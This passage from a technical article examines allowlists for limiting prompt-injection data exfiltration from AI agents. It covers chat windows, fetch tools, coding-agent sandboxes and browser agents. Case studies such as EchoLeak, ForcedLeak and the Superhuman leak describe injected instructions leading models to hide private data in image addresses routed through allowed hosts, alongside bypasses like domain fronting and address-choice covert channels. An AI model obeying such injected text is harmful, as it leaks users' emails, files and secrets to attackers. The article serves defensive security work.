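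*Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) gives a lower figure for the same keyword, 46.8%, because it counts all policies, including many that do not restrict scripts. Helme's crawl found CSP on 170,057 of the 819,002 sites that responded, compared with 1,365 sites in 2015. Only 1.6% of the policies use `'strict-dynamic'`. Sites often use CSP for simpler jobs. The most common complete policy in HTTP Archive's data on mobile pages only makes the browser switch insecure requests to secure ones.

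### What worked better

Google had good reason to look for an alternative to host lists. It had paid researchers over $1.2 million for XSS reports in two years, according to its *Reshaping web defenses with strict Content Security Policy* (2016). It then moved many of its services to Strict CSP. According to Report URI's *What ten years of CSP data says about reporting* (2026), XSS fell from 30% of Google's payments for vulnerability reports in 2018 to 4.1% in 2023.

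CSP alone does not explain this large drop. Google's engineers also used Trusted Types, a browser feature that stops a page from passing plain text to functions that could run it as code. A share of payments can also fall because payments for other kinds of flaw rise. Report URI sells CSP monitoring, so it has an interest in crediting CSP with the drop. Nonces also had weaknesses, and by 2017 Spagnuolo and Weichselbaum were giving talks about attacks that stole or reused them.

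Even critics of host lists saw them as a way for a security team to stop its own developers from adding scripts from companies it has not approved. *Securing web apps with modern browser features* (Weichselbaum, 2022) recommends a list for this purpose and notes that it is "Not intended to mitigate XSS". A developer who adds an unapproved advertising script is not trying to get around the list, so the list can be useful even if a determined attacker could bypass it. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* on CSP explains that a site can combine a policy that lists approved hosts with one that requires a nonce.

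Lists also work well for deciding which sites may display a page inside their own. An attacker can place an invisible copy of a bank's page over a harmless-looking one and trick visitors into clicking the bank's buttons. The `frame-ancestors` directive prevents this by listing the sites that may embed the page. In 2018, Roth and colleagues found it on 460 of their 10,000 sites, and 321 of these had lists that the older header for the same purpose could not express. The callback and library attacks do not bypass these lists, because the browser only checks which site is embedding the page and does not run that site's code inside the protected page.

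A list of hosts for scripts can also work if it is very short. GitHub allowed scripts from five sites in 2013. A year later it stopped using Google Analytics and moved its scripts and other files to two of its own subdomains, and by late 2015 it allowed scripts from only one host. It never allowed inline scripts. GitHub could do this because it controlled both the site and the files the site needed. The company with the office assistant similarly controls its own file server, but it doesn't control the web pages its staff ask the assistant to read.

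## Limiting the addresses an agent can reach

Attack A succeeds as soon as the attacker's server receives a web address containing the company's salaries, so a defence has to stop the request before it leaves. An address list does this by refusing every request to a destination the deployer has not listed.

Requests can leave an agent product by several routes. The window that displays the answer loads images, the fetch tool retrieves pages, programs that the agent runs open their own connections, and a browser agent moves from site to site. Different software controls each route, so a company may need several allowlists. As with CSP's directives, the least restrictive list sets the level of protection.

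### The window that displays the answer

Chat applications usually let the model format its answers in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and images. When an application displays an answer that includes an image, it immediately requests the image from the server named in the image's address. An injected instruction can get the model to add an image whose address contains private data, and the request then sends that data to the server. The model makes no tool call, so a harness that checks only tool calls will miss the leak.

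If the window is a web page, its developer can prevent this with CSP itself, which the browser enforces whatever the model writes. Microsoft did so for Bing Chat in May 2023 with a policy that generally stopped the page from loading images, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, whose author had reported the flaw.

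The blogger had reported the same flaw in ChatGPT, and OpenAI fixed it differently. Willison noted in December 2023 that ChatGPT's interface had begun checking with an OpenAI server that each image address was safe before displaying the image. Embrace The Red describes ways around this check, which was also missing from the macOS and iOS apps. OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025. Developers have to remember to add a check like this to each application, whereas a CSP header automatically covers every image on a page.

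Links are harder to control because CSP does not check where a user goes by clicking. OpenAI gives the example of a car search link that contains the user's city. The user may want that link, but opening it reveals their city to the search service. The ChatGPT app therefore asks the user to approve certain links before opening them.

A rule applied in one program doesn't cover other programs that may display the same answer. PromptArmor warns that Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of a link as soon as a message arrives, so a link from an agent can leak data before anyone clicks it. It also found that an answer one application had refused to display could leak data later, when a developer opened it in OpenAI's log viewer. The fix is to apply the same image rule in every program that displays the agent's output, and to turn off link previews.

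Some agents also display small interactive pages inside the chat. MCP Apps, an extension of a common protocol for connecting tools to agents, uses CSP for these pages. The tool's developer declares the domains the page needs, and the chat application builds a policy from the declaration. If the developer is honest, this limits which servers injected code in the page can contact, but a dishonest developer can declare their own server. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, ChatGPT's interactive apps run in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that detects unexpected communications and asks for the user's consent.

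### The fetch tool

The simplest rule for a fetch tool is a list of permitted sites. Developers who use Anthropic's web fetch tool can set one with `allowed_domains`. Willison considers this a strong protection if none of the listed sites can pass data to an outsider, but says finding such sites is tricky.

Anthropic also restricts the tool when the developer sets no list. When the tool was released in September 2025, the model could fetch only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, such as those in the user's messages or in search results. In attack A the agent has to build an address out of the salaries, and this rule would block that address because it had not appeared in the conversation.

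OpenAI uses a similar idea but looks for the address outside the conversation. Its crawler, a program that scans public web pages, records the addresses it finds in an index and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that before the agent opens an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the index. If the address is there, the agent may open it. Otherwise, the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

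The check works because the server can receive private data only if the address contains it. An address that the crawler found without access to the user's data is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For example, an address ending in this morning's salary figures will almost certainly not be in the index.

OpenAI considered a list of well-known sites but preferred the index for two reasons. Many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request that passes a check on the first address alone may still end at the attacker's server. People also visit far more sites than a short list could cover, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings, and users who see many false alarms learn to click through them.

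Checking every redirect before following it solves the first problem, unless the listed site itself records the data where the attacker can read it. With the index, the agent cannot add anything to an approved address, so neither the site nor a redirect receives any private text. The second problem is more serious for a general assistant such as ChatGPT than for a company's invoice agent, which may need only a few sites.

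OpenAI claims only that the check guards against quiet leaks through the address itself. A page in the index can still contain injected instructions or false information. The check also depends on the crawler's coverage. Some sites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, so ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to them. OpenAI uses the same mechanism in its browser, Atlas, and in Deep Research, a tool that searches the web at length to answer a question.

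### Reading only stored copies

A stricter option is to let the agent read the web without contacting any outside site. OpenAI offers this in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for people and organisations with sensitive data. The agent can browse only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* states that no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's controlled network. An attacker's server therefore receives nothing, even if the agent asks for one of the attacker's pages.

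OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists what users give up when they turn on the setting. Search results may be out of date or missing. Deep Research and agent mode are unavailable, ChatGPT may not display images from the web, and it cannot download files for analysis. Users cannot allow code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor, to use the network.

Data could still leave through connected applications. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks actions in these applications that conflict with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, it does not switch them all off, and the administrator has to choose which ones to permit. OpenAI advises against letting even a trusted application write data where an outsider might see the result, such as in a comment on a public page.

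OpenAI does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode stops every leak. Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own controls.

### The proxy around the agent's code

A coding agent writes and runs programs, and a harness often cannot determine from a command which addresses the program will contact. A command that starts a test suite, for example, may run thousands of lines of code written by other people. The restriction therefore has to apply to the program while it runs.

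Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits the addresses its commands can reach by running them in a sandbox. The operating system blocks a command's direct access to the network, so the command has to send its traffic to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on its behalf. The proxy checks the requested host name and opens the connection only if the name is on the allowlist. A program that does not use the proxy cannot connect at all, even to a listed host.

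According to Anthropic's documentation, the proxy looks up a host's IP address only after the host's name has passed the allowlist check. This order matters because a name lookup can itself carry data, as Van Acker and colleagues showed with browsers.

The other coding agents use broadly similar restrictions, but their defaults and coverage differ. The table draws on Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (for Codex on a user's own computer) and *Agent internet access* (for Codex in the cloud), and GitHub's documentation for its Copilot agent.

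| Agent | Default | What an entry matches | What the list does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Sandbox off; once on, the list is empty and a new host needs approval | Host name, with an optional port | The built-in web fetch tool, separate tool servers and hooks |
| Codex on a user's computer | No network for commands | Host name, with wildcards for subdomains | The web search tool, which has its own setting and reads stored pages by default |
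| Codex in the cloud | No network once setup is complete | Domain, with an optional limit on request methods | Setup scripts, which have full access |
| Copilot cloud agent | Firewall on, with a recommended list | A domain and its subdomains, or an address with its scheme, host and path | Separate tool servers and setup steps |

The separate tool servers in the table are programs that give an agent extra tools, such as access to a company's database. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. Both run outside the sandbox, so even if a developer allows Claude Code's commands to reach only one domain, a tool server may still be able to contact any site. Running the whole agent in a container, an isolated environment with its own network rules, restricts the tool servers and hooks too.

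The defaults leave other gaps. If Claude Code cannot start its sandbox, for example because a component is missing, it runs commands without one unless an administrator has configured it to stop. On a user's computer, Codex has one setting that turns on network access and another that limits it to a list of addresses. A developer who turns on only the first gives the agent's commands unrestricted network access.

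#### What the proxy cannot read

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that forwards it without decrypting it can read the host name but not the rest of the request. An attacker may be able to exploit this through domain fronting, which uses a network that serves many sites from the same machines. The program gives the proxy the name of a permitted site but names a different site inside the encrypted request. If the network uses the encrypted name to route the request, the data reaches a site that is not on the list. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and suggests that users who need a stronger guarantee use a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

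Encryption also makes it hard to limit request methods. A web request has a method, such as GET for retrieving a page or POST for submitting data. Codex in the cloud can block everything except GET and two other methods meant for reading, and the version that runs on a user's computer has a similar read-only mode. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (Vaughan, 2026), the local mode turns off one kind of encrypted tunnel completely because the proxy cannot check whether the requests inside it only read data.

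Blocking POST requests stops an agent from submitting many forms or uploading files, but it does not stop attack A, which needs only a GET request.

Host names cause another difficulty because their owners can change the addresses they lead to. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the attacker's name server first gives a harmless public address, which passes the proxy's check, and then an address inside the victim's network. A command could then reach an internal machine that outsiders cannot. Codex checks where a name leads before allowing it and blocks local and private destinations by default, but OpenAI calls the check best-effort. A complete defence would have to connect to the same IP address that the proxy checked. Claude Code refuses names that lead only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses, but it permits a listed name that leads to a company's private network,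 since many companies keep useful services there.

#### Who can add an entry

As with a CSP header, the attacker must not be able to change an agent's allowlist. This is harder to ensure for a coding agent, because it can edit files and its settings are stored in files. Claude Code's sandbox therefore stops commands from writing to those settings files, even in folders the user has allowed commands to access. This protection disappears if the user turns off the sandbox's file restrictions, so Anthropic recommends using file and network restrictions together.

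In CSP, a second policy can only restrict a page further, but some agents combine allowlists in a way that permits more sites. Copilot adds an organisation's list to the list for each code repository, so by default a repository's administrator can permit a site that the organisation has never considered. Claude Code also merges lists from several settings files. Both products let an organisation turn off local additions.

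Ready-made allowlists are often broad. OpenAI's preset for downloading software components contains about 70 domains, including those of GitHub, Google and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub's can let attackers steal data, because anyone can open an account there.

When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts*, it wrote that even a successful injection would be "fully isolated". It now tells users that the sandbox is not a complete boundary and that any environment with outgoing traffic can still leak whatever the agent can read. GitHub similarly warns that sophisticated attacks may get past Copilot's firewall.

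### The sites a browser agent may visit

An agent that controls a browser can do more damage on each site, because the user may already be logged in. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another's data, but the agent reads many sites and can carry information between them. A hostile page that takes control of the agent may be able to get around this separation.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes Google's design for limiting which origins an agent can read and act on. For each task, Chrome keeps two sets of origins. The agent may only read pages from origins in the first set, but it may also click and type on pages from origins in the second. For example, an agent asked to collect ingredients from a recipe site and order them from a grocer needs to read the recipe site but should be able to act only on the grocer's.

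The agent's main model proposes the origins, and a separate gating function decides whether they are relevant to the task. The gating function never receives the text of web pages, so an injected instruction cannot reach it directly. Chrome also withholds content from origins outside the sets, so if a recipe page contains an advertisement from another company's server, the model never receives the advertisement or any instruction hidden in it.

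A new address that is relevant to the task can still be unsafe, because the model could add private data to it. Chrome therefore has a further check that limits model-written addresses to known public ones, much as OpenAI's check does.

These sets are narrower than a list for a whole deployment, which has to include every site that any task might need. But part of the protection depends on the model Chrome uses to judge whether a new site is relevant, and that model may make mistakes. A relevant site can also both contain the attack and receive the stolen data. For example, a grocer's page may display a customer review that contains an injected instruction, and may also let the agent post the stolen data in a review that anyone can read.

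Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act, and planned to adjust the rules after seeing how they affected users' tasks. Chrome for Developers now similarly advises developers of other browser agents to restrict an agent to the origins relevant to the user's task.

### How much a destination check helps

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, compared checks on where data goes with checks that try to recognise the data. They gave an agent a fake secret and asked it to summarise a web page containing an injected instruction. The agent took one step, which could be a request to a web server. The attack counted as a success if the secret appeared in the answer or went anywhere except one trusted host.

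GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, resisted all ten plainly worded kinds of attack. When the researchers disguised the same request as a routine technical step, such as adding a checksum, the attacks succeeded 40% of the time on average, and the most effective wordings succeeded every time. In one version, the attacker's host name began like the trusted one but belonged to a different domain, and GPT-4o sent the secret there in 70% of trials. Software that compares the whole host name would detect the difference.

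The researchers then added a filter that searched outgoing requests for the secret and blocked any that would send it to an untrusted destination. An attacker could defeat the filter by asking the model to encode the secret first. In a set of attacks that mostly used encoding, 50.0% succeeded with the filter and 56.7% without it. An improved filter that decoded the expected encodings stopped all of these attacks, but it stopped none that used ROT13, a simple letter substitution the researchers had deliberately left out of its design.

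A list of permitted destinations reduced leaks through outgoing requests to zero, no matter how the model encoded the secret. Rahman and Kim point out that this follows by definition, since they counted a request as a leak only if it went to an unlisted host. A real list may include a host that passes data on, so the result does not show that real lists are safe. The comparison does show why checking the destination is more reliable than searching for the secret, since an attacker can keep finding new ways to disguise it. Rahman and Kim did not measure how often ordinary tasks need an unlisted site.

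Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) recorded the network traffic of an agent that summarised web pages in *Silent Egress*. The attacks caused a leak in about 89% of 480 runs, and checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. Splitting the secret across several requests also got past simple filters. They found that host lists and checks on redirects worked considerably better than defences in the prompt. They used a small open model and put the secret directly in its input, so the 89% figure is weak evidence of how often leading models would leak. The result about final answers is more general, because an agent can make other requests and still write a harmless summary.

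### Running attack A against an address policy

The office assistant does not run code, so its address policy has to cover only the answer window and the fetch tool. The company wants the assistant to read its public help site and a bank's exchange rates live. For the rest of the web, it decides that stored copies are good enough. In a notation invented for this example, the policy is:

```
answer-images:  none
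answer-links:   https://help.company.example
fetch-live:     https://help.company.example  https://rates.bank.example
fetch-stored:   any page already in the search provider's index
redirects:      check each new address against fetch-live
name-lookups:   only for hosts in fetch-live
anything else:  refuse
```

The attack again begins with a file search for salary data. The address policy does not restrict file searches, so the salaries enter the model's input.

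The model then generates a call to fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the salaries in the address. The harness extracts the host name, finds that it is not listed under `fetch-live`, and blocks the call without looking up the name, so nothing reaches the attacker.

The injected instructions may include alternatives, such as asking for a stored copy of the same address. The index won't have one, because the model has just made up the address from the company's salaries. The harness must then return an error. If it tried the live site instead, its request would send the salaries to that site.

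The model could also put the salaries in the address of an image in its answer, but the window will not load the image. If the model writes a link to the attacker's site instead, the window shows the link as plain text. A user could still open it by copying the address into a browser.

Finally, the model could request an address on the bank's site that contains the salaries and redirects to the attacker. The harness would refuse to follow the redirect, but the bank's server would already have received the salaries. Whether the attacker could then get them depends on what the bank's site does with requests.

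The policy therefore stops attack A as the attacker designed it, but it also prevents staff from using the assistant to read a page that appeared an hour ago or one that needs a login. It does not restrict the send-mail tool, so the attacker could instruct the agent to email the salaries instead.

### Leaking data through the choice of address

An agent that cannot add anything to an address can still choose which permitted address to open. Suppose an attacker owns a website with 36 pages in OpenAI's index. An injected instruction assigns one letter or digit to each page and tells the agent to open the pages that spell out a secret. Every address passes the check, and the attacker reads the secret from the order of the requests in the server's log. Embrace The Red described this method in 2023 and notes that OpenAI's technical paper on the check acknowledges it.

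Information theory gives the maximum rate. One choice among *k* addresses can distinguish *k* possible messages, which amounts to log₂(*k*) bits. If the agent makes *n* requests and may repeat addresses, there are *kⁿ* possible sequences, so the attacker can learn up to

*n* × log₂(*k*) bits.

An agent that can reach 36 addresses can reveal log₂(36), or about 5.17 bits, per request through its choice of address. A salary between 0 and 999,999 has a million possible values, or about 19.9 bits, so the agent could reveal it exactly in four requests. It would need two requests if it could reach 1,000 addresses, and 20 requests if it could reach two.

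An agent limited to 36 addresses would need about 770 requests to leak the exact salaries of 200 employees. An unrestricted agent could put the same 1,200 digits in a single web address. Restricting the agent to known addresses therefore makes bulk theft much slower, but it does little to protect a short secret. For example, an agent can reveal whether a company will accept a supplier's price, which is one bit, by opening one of two pages.

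The formula also shows that limiting the number of requests helps more than shortening the list. Cutting the list from 1,000 addresses to 500 removes only one of the about ten bits each request can leak, while halving the number of requests halves the total leak. *Exfiltration of personal information from ChatGPT via prompt injection* (2024) describes an attack that could leak only ten characters per prompt, because ChatGPT could then open at most ten addresses per prompt. An attacker could continue over several prompts, though a user might notice the delay.

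Embrace The Red suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or storing each page for a few minutes so that a second visit sends no request. With 36 addresses and no repeats, the agent can open the pages in 36! different orders, so the attacker can learn at most about 138 bits, or nearly 27 letters and digits. If the requests arrive out of order, the attacker learns only which pages the agent opened. That is one bit per page, or 36 bits in total, enough for about seven characters. An attacker can compensate by getting thousands of pages indexed.

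Banning repeat visits to an address does not help if each page can add new addresses to the permitted set. Anthropic's fetch tool originally let the agent follow links in pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that a researcher had used this to extract personal details letter by letter. Each page linked to a new set of pages for the next letter, so the agent never had to visit an address twice. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

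All these calculations assume that the attacker can see which address the agent chose. A site's owner can see requests to that site, and so can anyone else with access to its logs or visitor counts. Under the office assistant's policy, live requests go only to the company and the bank, so an outsider normally learns nothing from the agent's choice between them. Requests for stored pages go to the search provider, not to the attacker's server, even when the agent reads the attacker's pages.

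## Data leaks through addresses the policy allowed

The office assistant's policy lets it fetch live pages from a bank's site, which is safe only if the site does not pass on what it receives. Several AI companies assumed the same about the hosts on their own lists and were wrong. In six cases between 2023 and 2026, researchers got an AI product to send private data out through a host that its policy allowed.

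All six attacks leak the data through the address of an image in the model's answer. Each product's CSP stopped the browser from loading images from the attacker's server, so the researchers looked for an allowed host that would deliver the data instead.

### Hosts where anyone can publish

In 2023 Google gave its chatbot Bard access to users' email and documents. An attacker could share a document containing injected instructions with a user, and Bard might follow them when it read the document. Bard's CSP allowed images from any subdomain of `google.com` and `googleusercontent.com`. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Google Bard* explains that these entries were unsafe because Google's Apps Script service lets users write small programs that can have addresses on those same domains.

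The researcher wrote a program that copied any text in a request's address into a Google document, and found a setting that let the program run without a login. The browser treated the request as one for an image from Google. In the demonstration, Bard sent the opening words of the user's conversation to the researcher's document.

The researcher reported the flaw on 19 September 2023, and Google confirmed a fix a month later. Google did not change the CSP, and Bard still displayed images. The researcher guessed that a new filter kept data out of image addresses.

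Google made a similar exception for its own domains in Colab, an online notebook for running code. Embrace The Red later found that Colab showed a confirmation page before opening a link from the model, but only if the link led outside Google, so a link to anyone's Apps Script program opened without a warning. The flaw was less serious than Bard's because the user had to click the link.

Writer, which sells an AI writing assistant to businesses, had a CSP with a broader entry that allowed images from every subdomain of `cloudfront.net`. CloudFront is Amazon's network for delivering web content, and any customer can get a subdomain there. In November 2023 the security researcher Kai Greshake and PromptArmor hid instructions in white text on a white web page. When a user asked Writer to summarise the page, the assistant took 50 characters from the user's private files and put them in an image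 address on the researchers' CloudFront subdomain.

Willison recounts in *12 posts tagged “content-security-policy”* that the researchers sent Writer an explanation and a video on 29 November. Writer replied on 5 December that it did not consider this a security issue, because real customer accounts could not access any website. By 18 December the leak appeared to be fixed, but Willison still hoped Writer would publish details of its protections.

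A wildcard entry is reasonable if one organisation controls everything on every subdomain it covers. Google owned all the subdomains on Bard's list, but some ran programs written by other people. Writer's entry allowed the subdomains of every CloudFront customer, including any attacker who signed up.

### Hosts that fetch other addresses

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research department of a security company, found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. The user did not have to open the email, because Copilot could retrieve it while answering an ordinary question.

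Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack got past Copilot's defences. A classifier that looks for injected instructions missed the attacker's email because the text seemed to address its human recipient. A filter that removes outside links and images missed those written in an alternative Markdown notation. Copilot normally names its sources, but the email contained an instruction not to name the email as a source.

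The CSP was then the only remaining defense. Its list of image sources had 29 different entries, 11 of them with wildcards. Fourteen of the entries appeared twice, which suggests nobody was maintaining the list carefully.

The researchers searched the listed services for a relay and first found a feature of SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, that fetches content from whatever address a request contains. To use it, the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The researchers then found an address under `*.teams.microsoft.com` that fetched outside content without an invitation. Copilot could put a company secret into an address on the attacker's server, put that address inside the Teams address, and use the result as the address of an image.

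CSP's redirect check does not stop this kind of relay, because the Teams server made the second request and the browser had no redirect to check.

The attack could have exposed anything in Copilot's input, including earlier chats, emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, with no action needed from customers. Copilot also began to strip images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. Microsoft says the flaw affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system, although the researchers who attacked Bard and Writer had demonstrated such thefts in 2023.

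A year later, a different Microsoft service provided another relay. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the same product's company search, which accepted a prompt in a web address. An attacker could send a victim a link to Microsoft's real site that, when clicked, made Copilot carry out the attacker's prompt. In the other five cases, the instructions came from material that the model read.

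The prompt told Copilot to search the mailbox and put the subject line of an email into an image address. Copilot's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image.

The CSP allowed images from `*.bing.com`. Bing lets people search with a picture and fetches the picture from any address they supply, so Bing's server sent the attacker's server a request whose address contained the subject line. Subject lines can include login codes, and Varonis warns that the method could also have reached meeting details and company files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

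The list that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing's subdomains, so the fix for EchoLeak seems to have left a second relay in place. Varonis advises companies to treat any listed domain that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for data leaks.

### A listed domain that anyone could buy

Agentforce, an AI agent from the business software company Salesforce, works with its customers' sales records. Some of these records come from a public web form where anyone interested in a company's products can leave their details. Researchers at Noma Security attacked the agent without a relay or an unusual feature, by filling in such a form with instructions for it. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the new contact, it collected the email addresses of other contacts and put them in an image address.

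The image URL was on `my-salesforce-cms.com`, which Salesforce's CSP allowed. Salesforce had let the domain's registration lapse. The researchers registered it, and the stolen addresses arrived in their server's logs. The attack, known as ForcedLeak, got a severity score of 9.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

Roth and colleagues had found the same fault in the script lists of ordinary websites.

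Salesforce took back the domain and corrected its CSP. It also stopped its agents from sending output to addresses that a customer had not approved (The Hacker News, 2025). TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* dates this change to 8 September 2025. Under this system, Trusted URLs, a customer's administrator approves each outside domain in advance and chooses what it may be used for, such as images. Salesforce's own standard addresses need no approval.

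According to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*, when an agent answers in the Salesforce web application, software replaces every unapproved address with a placeholder before the browser displays the answer. This covers images, addresses in the code that styles the page, and clickable links, which CSP does not restrict. The software does not control the agent's other tools, so an agent that can send email still needs a separate defence.

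An administrator can still reintroduce the old faults. The system accepts wildcards. Each entry also applies to the customer's whole Salesforce installation, so a domain approved for an ordinary web page may be available to the agent too. PromptArmor advises administrators to avoid wildcards that cover sites that host user-generated content, and to allow images from a domain only if the agent needs them.

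### Forms that accept answers from anyone

Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators how to add an outside source and gives `docs.google.com` as its example. Data had already leaked through that host from another product, the email application Superhuman.

Superhuman's CSP allowed images from `docs.google.com`, which also hosts Google Forms. Anyone can create a form there and read the answers submitted to it. The form's creator can also write a link that contains an answer and submits it when opened. A browser requests an image the same way it opens a link, so loading an image from such an address also submits the answer.

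In the attack described in PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, a user asks for a summary of recent mail, and one of the messages contains injected instructions. The assistant puts the contents of the other messages into the address of the attacker's form and uses that address as the source of an image. PromptArmor obtained the full text of several sensitive emails in one answer, and parts of more than 40 emails in another test. The messages included financial, legal and medical information. In the Bard demonstration, the researcher took the first words of a conversation, so a leak through an allowed host can be much larger than that demonstration suggested.

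A rule that blocks POST requests would not have helped, because Google Forms also accepts answers by GET.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman turned off the vulnerable features on Monday, released a first patch the next day, and repaired other parts of its products by 18 December. PromptArmor reported further findings in January, which Superhuman patched before the two companies disclosed the flaw on 12 January 2026.

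*Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, published by PromptArmor in May 2026, describes a later attack that also used Google Forms. An email containing injected instructions made OpenAI's Codex submit other emails to an attacker's form, again through an image. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. The attack shows that attackers can reuse a method from one product against another, but it is not evidence that an allowlist failed, because PromptArmor does not mention a list of allowed image hosts in Codex.

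### What the lists achieved

The lists did not prevent the leaks in these six cases, but each one forced the attacker to find another flaw. According to Embrace The Red, the Bard attack was more complex than earlier ones on Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Claude because it needed a way around the CSP. Varonis writes that the CSP would have blocked SearchLeak if not for the Bing feature. Noma, quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, wrote that the theft "would have been impossible" without the lapsed domain.

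Superhuman Go, an assistant from the makers of Superhuman Mail, allows a rough comparison because it displayed images from any server. PromptArmor attacked it by putting a company's financial figures in the address of an image on PromptArmor's own server, so the attack didn't need Google Forms. Superhuman Mail's web search tool could also open any address, so an attacker who found nothing useful on the CSP's list could have used that tool instead.

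Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the same kind of direct theft from the consumer version of Copilot. The attacker's prompt told Copilot to collect data from the user's connected accounts, add it to the address of a page on the attacker's server, and summarise that page. Copilot's fetch tool sent the data to the attacker by opening the address, without needing a relay. Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches in August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence of its use in a real attack.

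It is harder to say how much work a list adds for the attacker. Ravia describes a tedious search through Microsoft's services, while Bard's wildcards looked so broad that the researcher expected from the start to find a way through. The work also has to be done only once for each product. Copilot's customers all relied on the same list, written by Microsoft, and Ravia notes that their administrators had no setting that could have prevented EchoLeak.

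These cases do not show how often a list stops an attack. Researchers publish the bypasses they find, and someone who finds none has little to report. The six failures might come from ten examined lists or from several hundred. Weichselbaum and colleagues could calculate a failure rate for web policies because they started from every policy in Google's index, including the ones they could not bypass. There seems to be no comparable survey of the lists in AI products.

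It is also uncertain whether criminals used any of these routes. Microsoft has denied that they used EchoLeak, and the published accounts of the other five describe demonstrations by researchers. A victim would find such a theft hard to notice, because the browser contacts only a host that the company trusts. Most of the people who found the flaws sell security products and have an interest in making them sound serious. But the vendors closed the routes, some within days, so there is little doubt that the flaws were real.

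### Repairs for each fault

The six cases have four different causes, and a repair for one does not necessarily help with the others.

| Why the listed address was unsafe | Cases | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The host is a relay: it fetches any address that a request contains | EchoLeak, SearchLeak | Remove the host, or list only a subdomain that lacks the feature |
| Customers or users can publish on the same domain | Bard, Writer | Replace the wildcard with the exact host name that serves the company's own files |
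| The domain's registration has lapsed | ForcedLeak | Delete entries that nobody uses, and keep checking who owns the rest |
| The attacker can open an account with the same service | Superhuman | Remove the service, or check which account or form each request is for |

The SharePoint route in EchoLeak relied on both a site the attacker had set up and a feature that fetched outside addresses. Replacing the SharePoint wildcard with only the company's own site would have closed that route but left the Teams relay open.

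Exact host names also help in lists that control incoming requests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude's extension for the Chrome browser accepted prompts from any subdomain of `claude.ai`. Koi Security found that an attacker could combine this wildcard with an XSS flaw. Any website a user visited could then give Claude instructions as if the user had typed them.

But listing exact host names would not have protected Superhuman, whose list already named `docs.google.com` exactly. The attacker's form and a company's own form are both on that host and differ only in the rest of the address. HUMAN Security's demonstration with Google Analytics exploited the same weakness. CSP can match a path, which is enough to pick out one form, but it cannot match the text after a question mark, where many services put the account number.

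A stricter rule avoids much of this by approving whole addresses. Glean makes an assistant that searches a company's documents. Its *Untrusted URL monitoring* explains that when a tool returns a link, administrators can choose to trust every address on the same domain or only that exact link. With exact matching, the software treats the link as untrusted if a model adds stolen text to it. OpenAI's check against its index of public pages relies on the same principle.

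Full matching would have caught the address in the Superhuman attack, because no tool had returned an address with the user's emails in it. It would also catch leaks through a relay, a shared domain or a lapsed domain, as long as the model had to add the data to an address. The administrator has to choose the setting that removes untrusted links, since the other setting only records them for review. Glean also lets administrators trust whole domains, including a recommended set, and it always accepts certain hosts, such as content delivery networks. Each of these exceptions allows addresses the model made up, so each host needs the same scrutiny as an entry in a CSP.

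The simplest fix is to display no images from the model, because all six leaks depended on the browser requesting an image automatically. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes a setting in Copilot Studio, the company's product for building agents, that lets an organisation turn off both images and clickable links. Users then lose charts and pictures in answers. A product could still show images that its own software had produced, provided the model could not choose their addresses.

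### Checking the office assistant's hosts

The office assistant's policy contains the line `answer-images: none`, so it would have stopped all six of these leaks in the form the researchers used. Its two live hosts still need checking, because the fetch tool can send data to them.

The company owns `help.company.example`, so a request with salaries in its address would reach the company's server. An outsider could read the salaries only if the site republished what it received. Many help sites have a search page that lists recent searches, or a comment form. The company should make sure that neither publishes the text of a request.

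The bank's site is harder to check because the company does not control it, and the bank might add a relay or a public form at any time. But the staff need only one page from it. The harness can therefore approve the full address of that page instead of the whole host:

```
fetch-live:   https://help.company.example
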